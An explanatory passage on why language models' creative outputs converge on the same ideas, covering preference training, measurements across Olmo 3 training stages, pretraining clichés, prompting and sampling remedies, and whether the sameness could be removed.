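where π₀ is its probability before this training, r is the reward, and β controls how close the model stays to where it started. Suppose a model chooses the river 60% of the time and the thief 40%, and raters' taste for the familiar gives the river an extra reward equal to β. The odds of the river are then multiplied by e, or about 2.7, and its share rises to 80%. A slight preference becomes a strong habit.

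Preference training is not the only cause of this sameness, though. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the variety of answers at each stage for Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points, with variety before any of this training set at 100%.

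| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety during instruction tuning, probably because all its example answers came from just two other models. The Instruct version started from that model and trained on examples from more sources, and some of the variety came back. RL-Zero, which went straight to reinforcement learning, kept nearly all of its variety. Some of the variety lost in tuning was only different wrong answers.

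One model often wrote stories about a lighthouse and a man called Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how two researchers traced this habit to 3,053 stories in the model's later training data.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the problem starts earlier. They took models that had been through only the first stage of training and asked them to complete "Here is a metaphor about time". The answers varied, and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, Meta's model chose a river 87% of the time, and two others chose a thief about as often. The models already had a favourite, and a chatbot-style opening was enough to bring it out. The researchers also tried to teach Meta's model that time is a sandwich. One example had no effect, but five to seven copies of it did.

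These findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. A model learns both clichés and alternatives in the first stage of training, and later training makes it answer nearly every request in the style associated with the clichés. Fortier and colleagues studied only metaphors on five topics, so the results might differ for other kinds of writing.

### What users can change

Users contribute to the sameness by typing short, ordinary requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five ways of rewording requests on 12 topics, such as asking the model to be a poet known for startling images or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. All five generally made the answers more varied. Among answers that expressed a clear idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the best rewordings. But the number of different ideas did not clearly rise, and the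 share of answers with no clear idea roughly doubled, so some of the extra variety may be vagueness.

Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the model for several answers and their probabilities. This seems to help mainly because it asks for several answers. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), the method did no better than simply asking for all the answers at once.

Changing the sampling settings adds less variety than one might hope. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, but raising it too far produces nonsense. Jiang and colleagues doubled the temperature and used min-p, which discards tokens far less probable than the top candidate, but most pairs of answers still had similarities above 0.8. They originally concluded that developers would have to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that nobody has shown that min-p increases variety,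 so its failure is weak evidence about other remedies that need no retraining.

### Can a removable cause support "never"?

Several of the causes above look removable, and a cause that developers can remove is evidence that models are limited now, not that they could never produce novel work. More varied examples restored part of Olmo's lost variety. Skobelev and colleagues went further by training four small models on people's answers to opinion surveys. At first, for most of these models, two answers from the same model were 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as answers from two people. With enough human data, the ratio came close to 1 for all four.

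They also found that some models started out more varied than human programmers on programming tasks, and that training on human programs made those models less varied. Models are therefore not always less varied than people. Survey answers and short programs are much simpler than novels, and nobody has shown that the same method would make a model's fiction as varied as a library's. But a critic who says that sameness is built into generative models needs to name a cause that no change of data, training or prompt could remove. Fortier and colleagues come closest to naming one, but their sandwich case shows that a handful of examples can change even a deep habit.

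Developers may still choose not to remove this sameness. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests on creative writing, the finished Olmo models had lost 63% of their variety, yet a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. A company that wants each user to like each answer has good reason to accept less variety, much as each writer in Doshi and Hauser's experiment had good reason to take the model's idea.

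More variety would not settle the argument about originality either. A model's survey answers could vary in exactly the proportions that people's do, and still include only answers that people already give.
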